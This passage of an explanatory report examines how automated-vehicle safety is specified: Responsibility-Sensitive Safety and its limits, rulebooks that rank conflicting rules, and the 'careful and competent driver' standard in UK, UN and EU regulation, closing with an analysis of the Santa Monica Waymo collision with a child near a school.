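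Measuring traffic is an obvious way to find them. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, used nearly three hours of drone recordings from a university campus in Aachen, Germany, and took the most extreme value in each scenario as the limit. In 328 cases of one vehicle following another, the lead vehicle never braked harder than about 2.0 m/s². Putting that value into the original RSS formula would give a minimum distance of zero in the example. The distance is meant to allow for emergency stops, which are too rare to turn up reliably in three hours of recordings.

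The choice of scenario also affects the result. Among 4,416 cases of pedestrians beside a vehicle's path, none moved sideways faster than 0.22 m/s. In the parked-car example, assuming this limit would allow a speed of 185 km/h. The 0.22 m/s limit is so low because the scenario includes only people whose paths never cross the vehicle's. Certad and colleagues treat people who cross as a separate scenario, but developers cannot tell in advance which limit to use if they do not know who will step out.

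### Ice, slopes and wrong measurements

Koopman and colleagues examined how well RSS works on real roads. Intel, which then owned Mobileye, funded the work and employed one of them, Jack Weast. On a 10% downhill slope, gravity reduces both cars' braking by about 1 m/s², which raises the safe distance in the example from 25.2 to 33.4 metres. In a bend, the tyres use some of their grip for turning, which leaves less for braking. The cars may also have different grip on the same road, for instance if the front car brakes on a cleared strip and the rear car slides on ice beside the strip.

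For two cars travelling at 25 m/s, Koopman and colleagues calculate a safe following distance of about 40 metres if both have good grip. If the rear car is on ice and the front car can brake extremely hard, the distance is 727 metres. A vehicle that always kept 40 metres would be dangerous on ice, but it would be useless if it always kept 727.

They propose dividing the operational design domain into many small regions, such as "flat, dry motorway" and "steep and icy", so that engineers can prove a safe distance for the worst case in each. The vehicle chooses a region based on evidence such as temperature and recent rain, so it can be cautious on a bridge in near-freezing weather before it detects any ice. They concede that this may seem only to move the uncertainty elsewhere, but they consider it an improvement because it separates what engineers can prove from the chance that the vehicle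 has chosen the wrong region. The choice of region is then critical to safety, and the proof does not cover it.

Sensor errors can also make the distance wrong, because the formula relies on measured speeds and positions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on separate sensor systems that back each other up, and say developers could validate these systems with about 100,000 hours of recorded driving. Koopman and colleagues reply that a run of bad measurements is always possible, and that a vehicle may not have time to collect enough extra measurements to rule one out.

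### RSS as a check on other software

Because RSS does not depend on how the rest of the software works, developers can use it to supervise a planner they do not fully understand. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a design where a complex controller normally drives. If the distance becomes unsafe, a simple controller takes over and carries out the proper response. The complex controller resumes driving once the vehicle is safe by a clear margin.

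A more recent extension covers cars that send some of their computing to a remote server. Wireless communication lengthens the response time, so the car needs more room. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, 2026) adds a *guarded* state between safe and dangerous. Suppose the car in the earlier example responds in 0.5 seconds using its own computer and in 1 second using the server, and takes 0.1 seconds to switch between them.

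| Gap to the car ahead | State | Action |
|---|---|---|
| More than 39.4 m | Safe | Keep using the server |
| 27.9 to 39.4 m | Guarded | Keep using the server, but get the car's own planner ready |
| Less than 27.9 m | Dangerous | Switch to the car's own planner and brake |

Dehler and colleagues tested this in simulation and on a real car. They report better safety than with earlier methods, but the car can use the server less often.

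### Not at fault and not harmful

A car can comply with RSS and still hurt someone. Suppose it is following another car at a safe distance, and the car in front swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle. If the following car has no room to swerve, it may hit the stationary vehicle. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that responsibility is unclear in this case. The following car was entitled to assume that the car in front was keeping a safe distance from whatever was ahead of it, and the car that swerved was not in the crash.

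Safe-distance rules could require drivers to allow for a hidden obstacle beyond every car ahead. At 30 m/s, even a car that brakes at 10 m/s² would then need a gap of about 45 metres, and many motorway drivers keep much less. Assuming that there is no hidden obstacle keeps traffic moving, but if the obstacle is a stationary vehicle, anyone in it bears some of the risk.

The fifth rule partly answers the criticism that RSS addresses only blame. Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety* explains that a vehicle must swerve into the next lane to avoid a sudden obstacle, even if this breaks a lane rule, provided that it does not cause another collision. If there is no safe way out, this duty does not apply, and RSS gives no reason to prefer hitting a parked car to hitting a cyclist because it does not measure how badly a collision would hurt someone.

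The sharp line between safe and dangerous is also a drawback when researchers use RSS to judge crashes. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) assigns responsibility for simulated crashes by replacing the tested vehicle's response with that of a reference model. It uses RSS only as an additional check and prefers a model that brakes gradually as risk rises, because human drivers do the same.

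If every available path ends in a collision, the fifth rule gives no further guidance. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) interprets RSS as giving priority to avoiding collisions for which the vehicle would be at fault, which may not be the most harmful ones.

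## Ranking rules that conflict

Sometimes a car is travelling too fast to stop before an obstacle in its lane and can avoid it only by swerving across a double solid line. A specification that lists "do not collide" and "do not cross a double solid line" forbids both staying in the lane and swerving, so a program that only checks for compliance would reject both. Most people would want the car to cross the line if the other lane is clear, but the list does not rank the two rules.

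Censi and colleagues, who developed their method at the self-driving car company nuTonomy, assume that a car must always do something, even when every option is bad. They therefore rank the rules so that software can pick the least bad drive when every possible drive would break a rule.

### What a rulebook contains

A *rulebook* is a set of rules and a ranking of them. Each rule assigns every possible drive a number, which is zero if the drive complies and grows with the violation. A drive here includes the movements of all other road users as well as the car's own.

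The way violations are measured matters because the car may have to break the rule. Suppose the speed limit is 45 km/h and a drive gets a violation score of 1 for any speeding. Once the car has exceeded the limit, it has no reason under this rule to slow down again. Censi and colleagues suggest counting the time spent above the limit instead. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid a collision still brakes. Uber's software in Tempe lacked a requirement of this kind.

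The ranking can be a *preorder*, in which one rule may outrank another, two rules may rank equally, or two rules may have no order between them. Drive *x* is at least as good as drive *y* if, for every rule *r* that *x* violates more than *y* does (*r*(*x*) > *r*(*y*)), there is a higher-ranking rule *r′* that *y* violates more than *x* does (*r′*(*x*) < *r′*(*y*)).

In other words, *x* may break a rule more than *y* does only if it does better on a more important rule. Swerving across the double line does worse on the line rule but better on the higher-ranked collision rule, so swerving is preferred. *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks* (2026) notes that the definition also prevents circular preferences. If path A beats B and B beats C, then C cannot beat A.

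### Four paths around an obstacle

Censi and colleagues work through an example in which a car can take any of four paths, *a* to *d*, when it meets an obstacle. For simplicity, they score three of the four rules as only 0 (kept) or 1 (broken).

| Path | Blockage | Lane keeping | Clearance | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| *b* | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second shortest |
| *c* | 0 | 1 | 0 | Second longest |
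| *d* | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

The obstacle blocks path *a*. Path *b* squeezes past within the lane, while *c* and *d* leave the lane to give the obstacle more room. Blockage is the most important rule and length the least important. Lane keeping and clearance fall between those two and are not ranked against each other.

Path *b* beats *a* because getting past the obstacle matters more than a short path. Path *d* also beats *a*, although *d* leaves the lane. Paths *c* and *d* score the same on the first three rules, so *c* beats *d* by being shorter. Paths *b* and *c* both avoid the blockage, but *b* breaks the clearance rule and *c* breaks the lane rule. Neither of these rules outranks the other, so *b* and *c* are *incomparable*, as are *b* and *d*.

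| Added priority | Paths from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Lane keeping above clearance | *b*, *c*, *d*, *a* |
| Clearance above lane keeping | *c*, *d*, *b*, *a* |

Two incomparable paths are not necessarily equally good. If *b* were as good as both *c* and *d*, then *c* and *d* would be equally good, but *c* is better than *d*. Until someone adds a priority, no path is better than *b* or *c*, and developers may choose either.

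Censi and colleagues tried ranking lane keeping above clearance, and the reverse, in planning software for a Renault Zoe research car that had to pass a stationary vehicle. With lane keeping first, the software planned a path that stayed in the lane and passed close to the vehicle. With clearance first, it planned a path that crossed the lane boundary.

### Adding detail without reversing earlier choices

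Once a rulebook prefers one drive to another, developers will want later additions to keep that preference. Censi and colleagues prove that three kinds of change always do:

- ranking two rules that had no order between them
- merging rules of equal rank into one, for instance by adding up their scores with positive weights
- adding a new rule below all the others.

In the example, *b* still beats *a*, *c* still beats *d* and *d* still beats *a* whichever priority developers add. This would let an authority publish a basic rulebook that is valid everywhere, which countries and then manufacturers could refine. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) adds that developers can refine any rulebook into a complete ranking, and that the best choice under the complete ranking is also one of the best under the original.

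The theorem does not cover a new rule that belongs near the top, and some of the most serious omissions are rules of this kind. If developers discover that they forgot about police officers, they have to rank "follow an officer's directions" above the rule on red lights. This may reverse earlier preferences, so they have to check those again. The conflict behind Waymo's school bus recall would be easier to repair, because both requirements already existed. If there had been no order between them, ranking "stay stopped for a school bus" above "do not hold up a bus" would have left every other strict preference intact, including any that were wrong.

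### Strict rankings and weighted sums

Developers more often combine rules by giving each a weight and adding up the weighted violations. Suppose a car is behind a cyclist, and leaving the required gap when passing is more important than avoiding delay. Each centimetre short of the gap adds 5 points, each second of delay adds 1 point, and the car chooses the option with the lower total.

| Option | Shortfall | Delay | Weighted sum |
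|---|---|---|---|
| Pass now | 10 cm | 2 s | 52 |
| Wait for a wider stretch | 0 cm | 60 s | 60 |

The car waits under a strict ranking, because waiting is better on the more important rule, but it passes under the weighted sum. Raising the weight of the gap to 6 points changes the totals to 62 for passing and 60 for waiting, so the car waits. But if the next wide stretch is 90 seconds away, the car passes again. Whatever weight developers choose, a long enough delay will outweigh the shortfall. Halder and colleagues describe weights as highly dependent on the scenario and laborious to tune.

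Weights can reproduce a strict ranking if each rule has only a few possible scores. In Halder and colleagues' example of the broken-down vehicle, collisions score 0 or 1, lack of progress scores 0 to 6 and leaving the lane scores 0 to 3. The total is 32 × collision + 4 × lack of progress + leaving the lane. The last two terms add up to at most 27, so they can never outweigh a collision. A path that overtakes and returns to the lane scores 5, one that keeps to the lane but makes little progress scores 20, and one that collides scores 48. A single total lets developers use ordinary optimisation software, which normally handles one objective at a time.

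### Tiny gains and large losses

Strict rankings have the opposite weakness to weighted sums. Halder and colleagues compare two drives. The first violates a higher rule by 3.005 and a lower rule by 100, while the second violates them by 3.006 and 2. The first drive wins because it is better by 0.001 on the higher rule, and it would win however badly it violated the lower one. In the cyclist example, the car would wait for an hour to avoid falling short by a millimetre. Hardly anyone would want this, so the weighted sum may be closer to the intended behaviour in this case.

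Halder and colleagues sort violations into bands by severity. Exceeding the speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h could count as the same violation, while exceeding it by 10 km/h would count as a worse one. Two drives in the same band tie on that rule, and the next rule decides which ranks higher. This can reverse the order the drives had before banding, which is often the purpose.

Bands reduce the oversensitivity but do not remove it. If a band ends at 5 km/h, 4.9 and 5.1 fall into different bands, and a tiny difference is decisive again. Halder and colleagues also tested bands on 10,000 artificial problems and found that narrower bands gave results closer to the strict ranking. This helps developers who want the strict ranking, but it is not evidence that narrow bands suit people better, since very narrow bands bring back the oversensitivity.

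Another reply is to set an acceptable level of risk for each rule. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) treats all drives below that level as equally good on the rule, so the car does not give up everything else to reduce an already small risk. Above that level, even tiny differences in risk still determine which drive ranks higher.

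### When the outcome is uncertain

The original rulebook compares complete drives, including what other road users did. A car has to act before that information is available, and its actions can affect what others do. In Wongpiromsarn's example, which uses illustrative probabilities, a car is travelling at 15 m/s towards a group of pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. Some may step into the road, and a few would take a slowing car as an invitation to cross.

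| What the car does | Chance that someone steps out | Speed at impact | Average squared impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its speed | 0.1% | 15 m/s | 0.225 |
| Slows gently | 1% | 13.2 m/s | 1.75 |
| Brakes hard to a stop | 2% | No collision | 0 |
| Keeps its speed but moves over by 1 metre | 0.1% | No collision | 0 |

Avoiding collisions with pedestrians ranks first and lane keeping second. Traffic flow and passenger comfort come below them, with no order between the two. Even so, any of the four options can be the best one:

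- If developers accept a 0.1% chance of a collision, the car keeps its speed, because this breaks no other rule.
- If they demand a lower chance, it brakes hard or moves over, depending on whether they accept leaving the lane by a metre.
- If they judge options by the worst possible impact, accept one at 13.2 m/s but not at 15 m/s, and do not accept leaving the lane, it slows gently.

Slowing gently is worse on average than keeping speed, because it makes people ten times as likely to step out. Developers therefore have to specify the order of the rules, how to measure risk, and how much risk is acceptable. A regulator who set only the order would leave the car's behaviour towards these pedestrians almost entirely to the manufacturer.

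### Ranking ten times a second

A ranking is useful on the road only if the car can apply it quickly. The usual method for a strict ranking solves one optimisation problem for each level, and each solution restricts the next. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, consider this too slow for a car that replans ten times a second. Their planner, built mainly at the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, solves a single problem that penalises violations at four levels: safety, regulations, comfort and efficiency. The penalties differ by orders of magnitude from one level to the next.

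Half of the solutions took 28 milliseconds or less. The solver had a time limit of 90 milliseconds, and the slowest solution took 104. About 12% of runs reached the limit and used the best answer found by then. The planner also records how far it relaxed each rule, which would help an investigator find out why a car crossed a line.

The planner gains its speed by giving up the strict ranking. Hajieghrary and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough benefit lower in the ranking can still outweigh a safety rule. The penalty also grows with the square of the violation, so very small violations are barely penalised, even at the top level. In 150 simulated scenarios, the planner complied with safety and traffic rules about as well on average as the recorded human drivers, but it did slightly worse on speed limits and on staying on the drivable surface. The simulator supplied perfect information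 about the surroundings, and 12 of the 25 rules used for scoring had no term of their own in the planner, including those on stop signs and on yielding at pedestrian crossings.

Wongpiromsarn's paper on optimal control instead keeps the strict ranking. The method goes through the rules from highest to lowest priority and discards options that cannot be among the best. Developers can stop it at any time and still get a choice, with a guaranteed limit on how far that choice falls short on each rule. For this guarantee, developers must know how sharply each risk can change when the car's behaviour changes slightly, which may be hard to establish on a real street.

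Halder and colleagues think a safety operator or an automated check should approve any drive that deliberately breaks a rule, and that without approval the car should carry out a fail-safe manoeuvre. An operator could reasonably approve a slow drive around a broken-down van, though the San Francisco power cut showed how hard it is to handle requests from many cars at once. In an emergency swerve, only an automated check would be fast enough.

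### How well one ranking matches human preferences

In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) tested whether people agree with a fixed ranking. They collected 19 rules from earlier work, ranging from not hitting pedestrians to avoiding jerky movements. There are more than 10³⁵ ways to order 19 rules, so they sorted the rules into seven groups and ranked the groups.

Chang and colleagues compared the ranking with the Reasonable Crowd data, which Helou and colleagues published in 2021. The data cover 92 scenarios, each with several possible drives, and record how many people preferred one drive to another. For one pair of drives, eight people chose the first and two the second. From these votes, Chang and colleagues estimated which drive in each pair the group as a whole preferred, which random guessing would get right about half the time.

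| Method | Agreement with the group |
|---|---|
| One fixed ranking | 80.9% |
| The same ranking with tuned thresholds | 81.8% |
| A machine-learning model (random forest) | 82.3% |
| The best ranking for each scenario | 86.0% |

The fixed ranking did well for one written without the data, and it is much easier to inspect than the machine-learning model. Results varied by about two percentage points depending on how the data were split, so the first three methods are hard to tell apart.

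The 86% is weaker evidence because Chang and colleagues appear to have chosen the ranking for each scenario using the same preferences on which they then scored it, and they report no test on held-out data. With the safety group fixed at the top, the other four groups they tested could be ordered in 24 ways. Picking the best of 24 for every scenario would raise the score even if the differences between scenarios were just noise. The figure is more informative as an upper limit, because even the best order of these groups for each scenario left 14% of the preferences unexplained.

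Chang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to differences between people, because the median individual agreed with the group only about 84% of the time. That figure is a useful comparison, but a rulebook could in principle exceed it by always matching the majority, even if each individual often does not.

The wording of the rules also affected the results. The original rule requires the whole vehicle to be on the correct side of the road. When Chang and colleagues required this only of the vehicle's centre, 69 preferences changed and agreement fell from 81.0% to 78.9%, although the ranking stayed the same. A different rule decided the outcome in 171 comparisons. Adding up all shortfalls in clearance, instead of using only the largest, changed just six preferences. People debating priorities could therefore overlook a choice of wording that matters more.

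### Whether one order suits every situation

The test leaves out the conflict between making progress and following traffic rules, which occurs constantly in cities. With the available data, Chang and colleagues could not include progress or comfort, which they rank lowest. They argue that this low rank means including them would not reduce agreement, but that assumes people would rank them lowest too. Under the default order, a car would wait indefinitely behind a broken-down van rather than cross to the wrong side of an empty road. Halder and colleagues' ranking would let it overtake.

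Chang and colleagues do not intend the default ranking for every situation. An ambulance on duty could rank progress above keeping to the correct side, and a car with weak brakes could rank distance higher. *DriveCritic* (2025) similarly finds that automated scores and human preferences often differ depending on context. For example, a driver who makes little progress may have a good reason to be cautious.

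Rankings that depend on context fit people's preferences better, but developers again have to list the conditions under which each ranking applies, and the car has to recognise the situation. If it mistakes a queue at a red light for a row of parked cars, it may apply a ranking that allows it to pull out and pass the queue.

Changing what a rule measures may sometimes help more than changing its rank. *DriveJudge* (2026), which uses AI models to evaluate driving, gives edging across a double yellow line because of a stopped truck as an example of reasonable driving, and staying in the opposite lane for too long as an example of unreasonable driving. A rule that measured the time spent across the line, and set an acceptable limit, could capture much of this difference without a separate ranking for stopped trucks.

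### Whether blame should count

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety distinguishes collisions a car causes from those it does not, and a rulebook can do the same by giving each kind its own rule. Censi and colleagues tested this with a car travelling at 9.5 m/s. Two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one coming the wrong way in the car's lane and the other in the opposite lane. With braking limited to 3.5 m/s², the car could not avoid hitting at least one of them.

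When the rules treated all collisions equally, the software planned to swerve and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave the car more distance to slow down. When the rules gave priority to avoiding collisions for which the car would be at fault, the software planned to stay in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed.

Staying in lane can be defended, because swerving transfers the danger to someone who was driving correctly and is harder for other road users to anticipate. But a ranking based on fault also accepts a harder impact for the passengers of the driver who made the mistake, and they are not to blame. Developers could rank harm to people first and use fault only to choose between similar levels of harm. They would need to group harm into bands or set acceptable levels, since otherwise even a trivial difference in harm would override fault.

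Blame may also matter when there is no collision. In one scenario in the Reasonable Crowd data, several pedestrians walk up close to the car. The default ranking favours an evasive manoeuvre to restore the gap, but most people preferred the car to keep its course. Chang and colleagues suggest that this is because the pedestrians had made the gap too small. That is plausible, but the data show only which drive people chose, and people may simply have disliked the sudden manoeuvre.

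The best ranking for that scenario put predictable behaviour above keeping a distance. Applying this ranking generally would be risky, because a car still has to keep its distance from people who approach it carelessly. A narrower fix would be for the clearance rule to count shortfalls in distance that the car causes separately from those that others cause.

### Who decides the order

Censi and colleagues think that national or global regulations, not engineers, should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after an informed public debate. They would leave the remaining choices to manufacturers. In their view, the only undisputed part of the ranking is that human safety comes first.

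Ranking rules becomes harder as their number grows. In 2019, nuTonomy's software used about 15 rules to drive in a limited area. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals". They would sort these rules into a dozen or so groups. The public could debate the order of the groups, though not of every pair of rules.

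Another option is to learn the order of the rules from people's choices between drives, as Chang and colleagues did for each scenario. They concede that learning preferences accurately from data is still difficult. The people choosing bear none of the risk, and a majority might prefer drives that are convenient for passengers but unpleasant for cyclists. Their choices could inform a regulator's decision but are a poor substitute for it.

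Manufacturers rank rules even when they don't write the ranking down. Chang and colleagues describe a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, which they interpret as putting passenger comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. A written rulebook would let a regulator object to that priority before a car acted on it.

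## The careful and competent driver as a standard

A regulator can specify a standard of conduct instead of writing and ranking detailed rules. Anyone can check compliance with a rule such as "Do not exceed 25 mph" using a speedometer. A standard such as "Drive as a careful and competent driver would" applies outside a school, on a flooded lane and in front of a police officer without mentioning any of them, but somebody has to work out what such a driver would do in each place.

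Driver assistance systems did not need an explicit standard of this kind. *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024) explains that as long as a driver can overrule the system, the driver's abilities serve as the reference for acceptable risk. A vehicle without a driver needs a different reference, and regulators and companies use at least four.

### Four reference points

- The *average driver* is a statistical standard. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone.
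- The *careful and competent driver* has the necessary skills and uses them. In Britain this is the legal benchmark for whether a person is driving safely, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026).
- The *idealised attentive driver* never looks away and never gets tired. In practice this is usually a computer model of how quickly and how hard such a driver would brake.
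- The *absence of unreasonable risk* describes an outcome, not a driver. Some risk may remain if it is acceptable, so somebody has to decide how much is acceptable.

The average crash rate can be much higher than a careful driver's. Suppose 90% of drivers are careful and have one injury crash per million miles, while the other 10% drive drunk or distracted and have 11. If they all drive the same distance, the average is two. A vehicle with 1.5 injury crashes per million miles would be safer than that average but more dangerous than nine drivers out of ten.

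RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, warned the government that an overall comparison with human drivers may hide important differences, because human performance varies with experience, impairment and conditions. For instance, an automated vehicle could have fewer crashes overall than human drivers do but hit more cyclists.

The best evidence comparing automated vehicles with the average driver favours Waymo. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper, cites Waymo's research on 56.7 million driverless miles in the United States, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers. Waymo also reports 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. Careful drivers would better this record only if their rate of serious-injury crashes were less than 15% of the average driver's, which would be a very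 large difference. But the record covers only one company, and it does not show how the same vehicles would perform in Britain.

### What the regulations require

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write a *statement of safety principles* with two aims. Automated vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and British roads should be safer with automated vehicles than without them. The second aim is closer to a comparison with the average driver, because it depends on the traffic that automated vehicles replace.

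The draft statement, published in June 2026, sets the standard at the level of a careful and competent driver, which is the lowest the Act allows. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought this too low for machines that never get tired. The Department for Transport replies that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that a stricter British rule would go beyond international requirements and delay the safety benefits. One respondent also worried that overcautious vehicles would provoke other drivers to drive more aggressively.

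The draft's ten principles include obeying traffic law and the Highway Code, responding to hazards proactively, adapting to road and weather conditions, behaving predictably and responding to instructions from the emergency services. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to the law firm CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* states that the government plans to have secondary legislation in place by the second half of 2027.

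*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin et al., 2025) points out that UN Regulation 157 and the EU's Regulation 2022/1426 both call a risk unreasonable if it is "increased compared to a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". Neither regulation defines risk itself, so a manufacturer could compare injuries, broken traffic rules or disruption to traffic, and reach a different conclusion with each.

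| Instrument | Standard | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | A careful and competent driver, and safer roads overall | Consultation on the draft principles closed in September |
| UN Regulation 157 | No unreasonable risk, with models of a competent driver for some events | In force, with later amendments |
| The UN's global regulation | Safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver" | Adopted in June 2026 and expected to enter into force in January 2027 |
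| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | No unreasonable risk, with acceptance criteria set by the manufacturer | In force since 2022 |

The wording for the global regulation comes from the draft that the Department for Transport quoted a week before its adoption.

Under the EU's approach, the manufacturer must define the criteria for judging the remaining risk in its vehicle's operational design domain, as Salem and colleagues note. Two companies could therefore choose different criteria for the same streets and both follow the regulation.

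Germany's national rules for Level 4 vehicles compare them inconsistently with ordinary traffic. One passage allows a vehicle that does not significantly endanger people beyond the risk typical of local traffic, while another calls for evidence that it is safer than human-driven vehicles. Nolte and colleagues regard these targets as contradictory, since a vehicle exactly as safe as local traffic would meet the first but fail the second.

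### How to test for careful driving

The simplest test would be a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The Department for Transport decided against one, partly because British pilots will be too small to produce enough data. If careful drivers had one serious crash every 5 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 15 million miles without a serious crash to give 95% confidence that it was no worse than them. Twenty vehicles each driving 50,000 miles a year would take 15 years to cover that distance. Crash figures are also available only once the vehicles are on the road, and the police records needed for comparison are unreliable in some regions.

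The department therefore wants examiners to look at behaviour. Britain's driving test and vehicle approval agencies have drawn up a set of behavioural competencies using the framework that driving examiners apply to people. They apply first to vehicles in commercial pilots. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar method for automated lane keeping, and compares the system with a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

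The department reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as such drivers. This is plausible, but it assumes that a few test drives represent the rest. An examiner can judge a person from one short drive because someone who handles several junctions well will usually handle the next. Software may be less consistent. Many of the Waymo vehicles that broke the law on school buses stopped at first, and an examiner who saw only the stop would have had no reason to fail them.

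Developers also use response-time models, which estimate when an attentive driver would start braking and then calculate the speed at impact. In a simple version, a vehicle travels at speed v when a hazard appears at distance d. The driver responds after time t and brakes at a constant rate b. If the vehicle has not reached the hazard by the time it starts braking, the impact speed u is given by:

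u² = v² − 2b(d − v·t)

If the right-hand side is zero or negative, the vehicle stops in time.

UN driver models apply this standard to particular events, such as another vehicle cutting in or the vehicle ahead braking. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) states that an automated vehicle that outperforms the models counts as safer than a competent and careful driver. It describes such events as ethically straightforward, because everyone involved benefits if the vehicle avoids a crash.

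Suryana and colleagues also describe *roadmanship*, a concept that Fraade-Blanar and colleagues proposed in 2018. It covers both not creating hazards and responding well to hazards that others create. A response-time model tests only the second, because it takes the vehicle's speed and position as given. A driver who speeds past a school but brakes very well would do well in the model, though few people would call that driver careful.

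### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The vehicle had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned into 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, went round its front and crossed quickly behind a large SUV. The Waymo vehicle was travelling at 17 mph. It braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She had minor injuries and did not need to go to hospital.

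Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the vehicle detected her as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo presents this difference as evidence of a safety benefit.

The comparison is useful for judging reactions. If both drivers brake at 7 m/s², starting about 0.3 seconds earlier is enough to cut the impact speed from 14 mph to 6 mph. But the human in "the same situation" presumably also arrives at 17 mph, so the model cannot show whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly.

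The next table varies the speed, assuming the girl comes into view 6 metres ahead and every driver brakes at 7 m/s². These distances and response times are invented, and chosen to come close to Waymo's two results at 17 mph.

| Speed before braking | Impact speed if the driver responds in 0.3 s | Impact speed if the driver responds in 0.6 s |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 21 mph | 25 mph |
| 17 mph | 5 mph | 14 mph |
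| 15 mph | Stops in time | 9 mph |
| 12 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

In this example, a person approaching at 12 mph avoids the girl despite reacting more slowly than the vehicle, which approaches at 17 mph and hits her.

The result for a fast-reacting vehicle at 15 mph does not depend on the invented figures. With constant braking, a vehicle's squared speed falls by the same amount for every metre it travels. The Waymo vehicle slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph, so its squared speed fell by more than 17² − 6², or 253. The squared speed of a vehicle at 15 mph is 225, so it would have stopped before reaching the girl if it had first detected her at the same distance, responded as quickly and braked as hard.

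The difference between 15 and 17 mph matters because the vehicle had left a 15 mph zone about 40 feet before the collision site, a distance it would cover in 1.6 seconds at 17 mph. The collision happened in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, so a specification that only required the vehicle to obey the posted limit would not have required it to drive more slowly there.

A careful driver might have found reasons to expect a child. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the regulator's investigation, mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. It describes the SUV as double-parked, while the NTSB places it in a queue at a stop sign. The difference affects what a driver should have expected, because double-parking near a school at drop-off time is a stronger sign than queueing that a child may get out.

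After a collision, it is easy to say what the right speed would have been. Slowing to 12 mph beside every queue of traffic would make city trips much longer, and Nolte and colleagues warn that excessive caution sacrifices the mobility people want from the vehicle. Outside a school at 8:30 am, however, slowing down would add only a few seconds, and the danger is much easier to foresee. The earlier parked-car example for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety gave a top speed of about 11 mph even for a pedestrian at walking pace, although its requirement was deliberately strict.

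The four reference points lead to different verdicts. Waymo's vehicle probably compares well with an average driver, since anyone driving at the legal limit would have hit the girl much harder. Waymo calculates that the vehicle also did better than an idealised attentive driver. Its speed before she appeared mainly determines whether it drove as a careful and competent driver would. Judging whether the risk was unreasonable also requires knowing how often Waymo's vehicles pass schools at such speeds and how often a child runs out.

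NHTSA is asking about the vehicle's speed as well as its reaction. It opened its investigation to find out whether the vehicle exercised "appropriate caution" so close to a school, and expects to examine its "intended behavior" in school zones and neighbouring areas. "Intended" here mostly means what Waymo specified. The agency's questions, reproduced in a reply from Waymo, cover how the company maps school zones and determines their speed limits, and how its vehicles detect groups of children. Waymo's answers are not public. They would show whether the company had specified a lower speed near schools that the vehicle failed to keep to, or had not specified one. The Straits Times mentioned the investigation in November 2026 without reporting an outcome.

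### Whether the standard only restates the problem

A sceptic could object that "drive carefully and competently" specifies the intended behaviour no better than "drive as people want", and so leaves the semantic gap as wide as before. The British consultation lends this some support. The earlier call for evidence produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving, and participants in six public workshops often found the phrase somewhat ambiguous. The draft principles add detail, but one calls for "timely and contextually appropriate action", and a developer still has to find out what is appropriate.

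Defenders of the standard usually point out that courts have long applied similar ones to human drivers. Courts do not need a complete definition because they decide one case at a time, with the facts in front of them. After enough decisions, drivers and their insurers have a fair idea of what the standard requires. Developers, however, have to interpret it before a case arises, as they do with any vague rule.

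Even so, the courts' method can change the behaviour of automated vehicles more widely than that of human drivers. A ruling that one driver went too fast past a school may have little effect on other drivers, but if a regulator reaches the same conclusion about an automated vehicle, the manufacturer can lower its whole fleet's speed past schools within days. This adds a rule that the specification lacked, although someone may have to get hurt before anyone considers the case.

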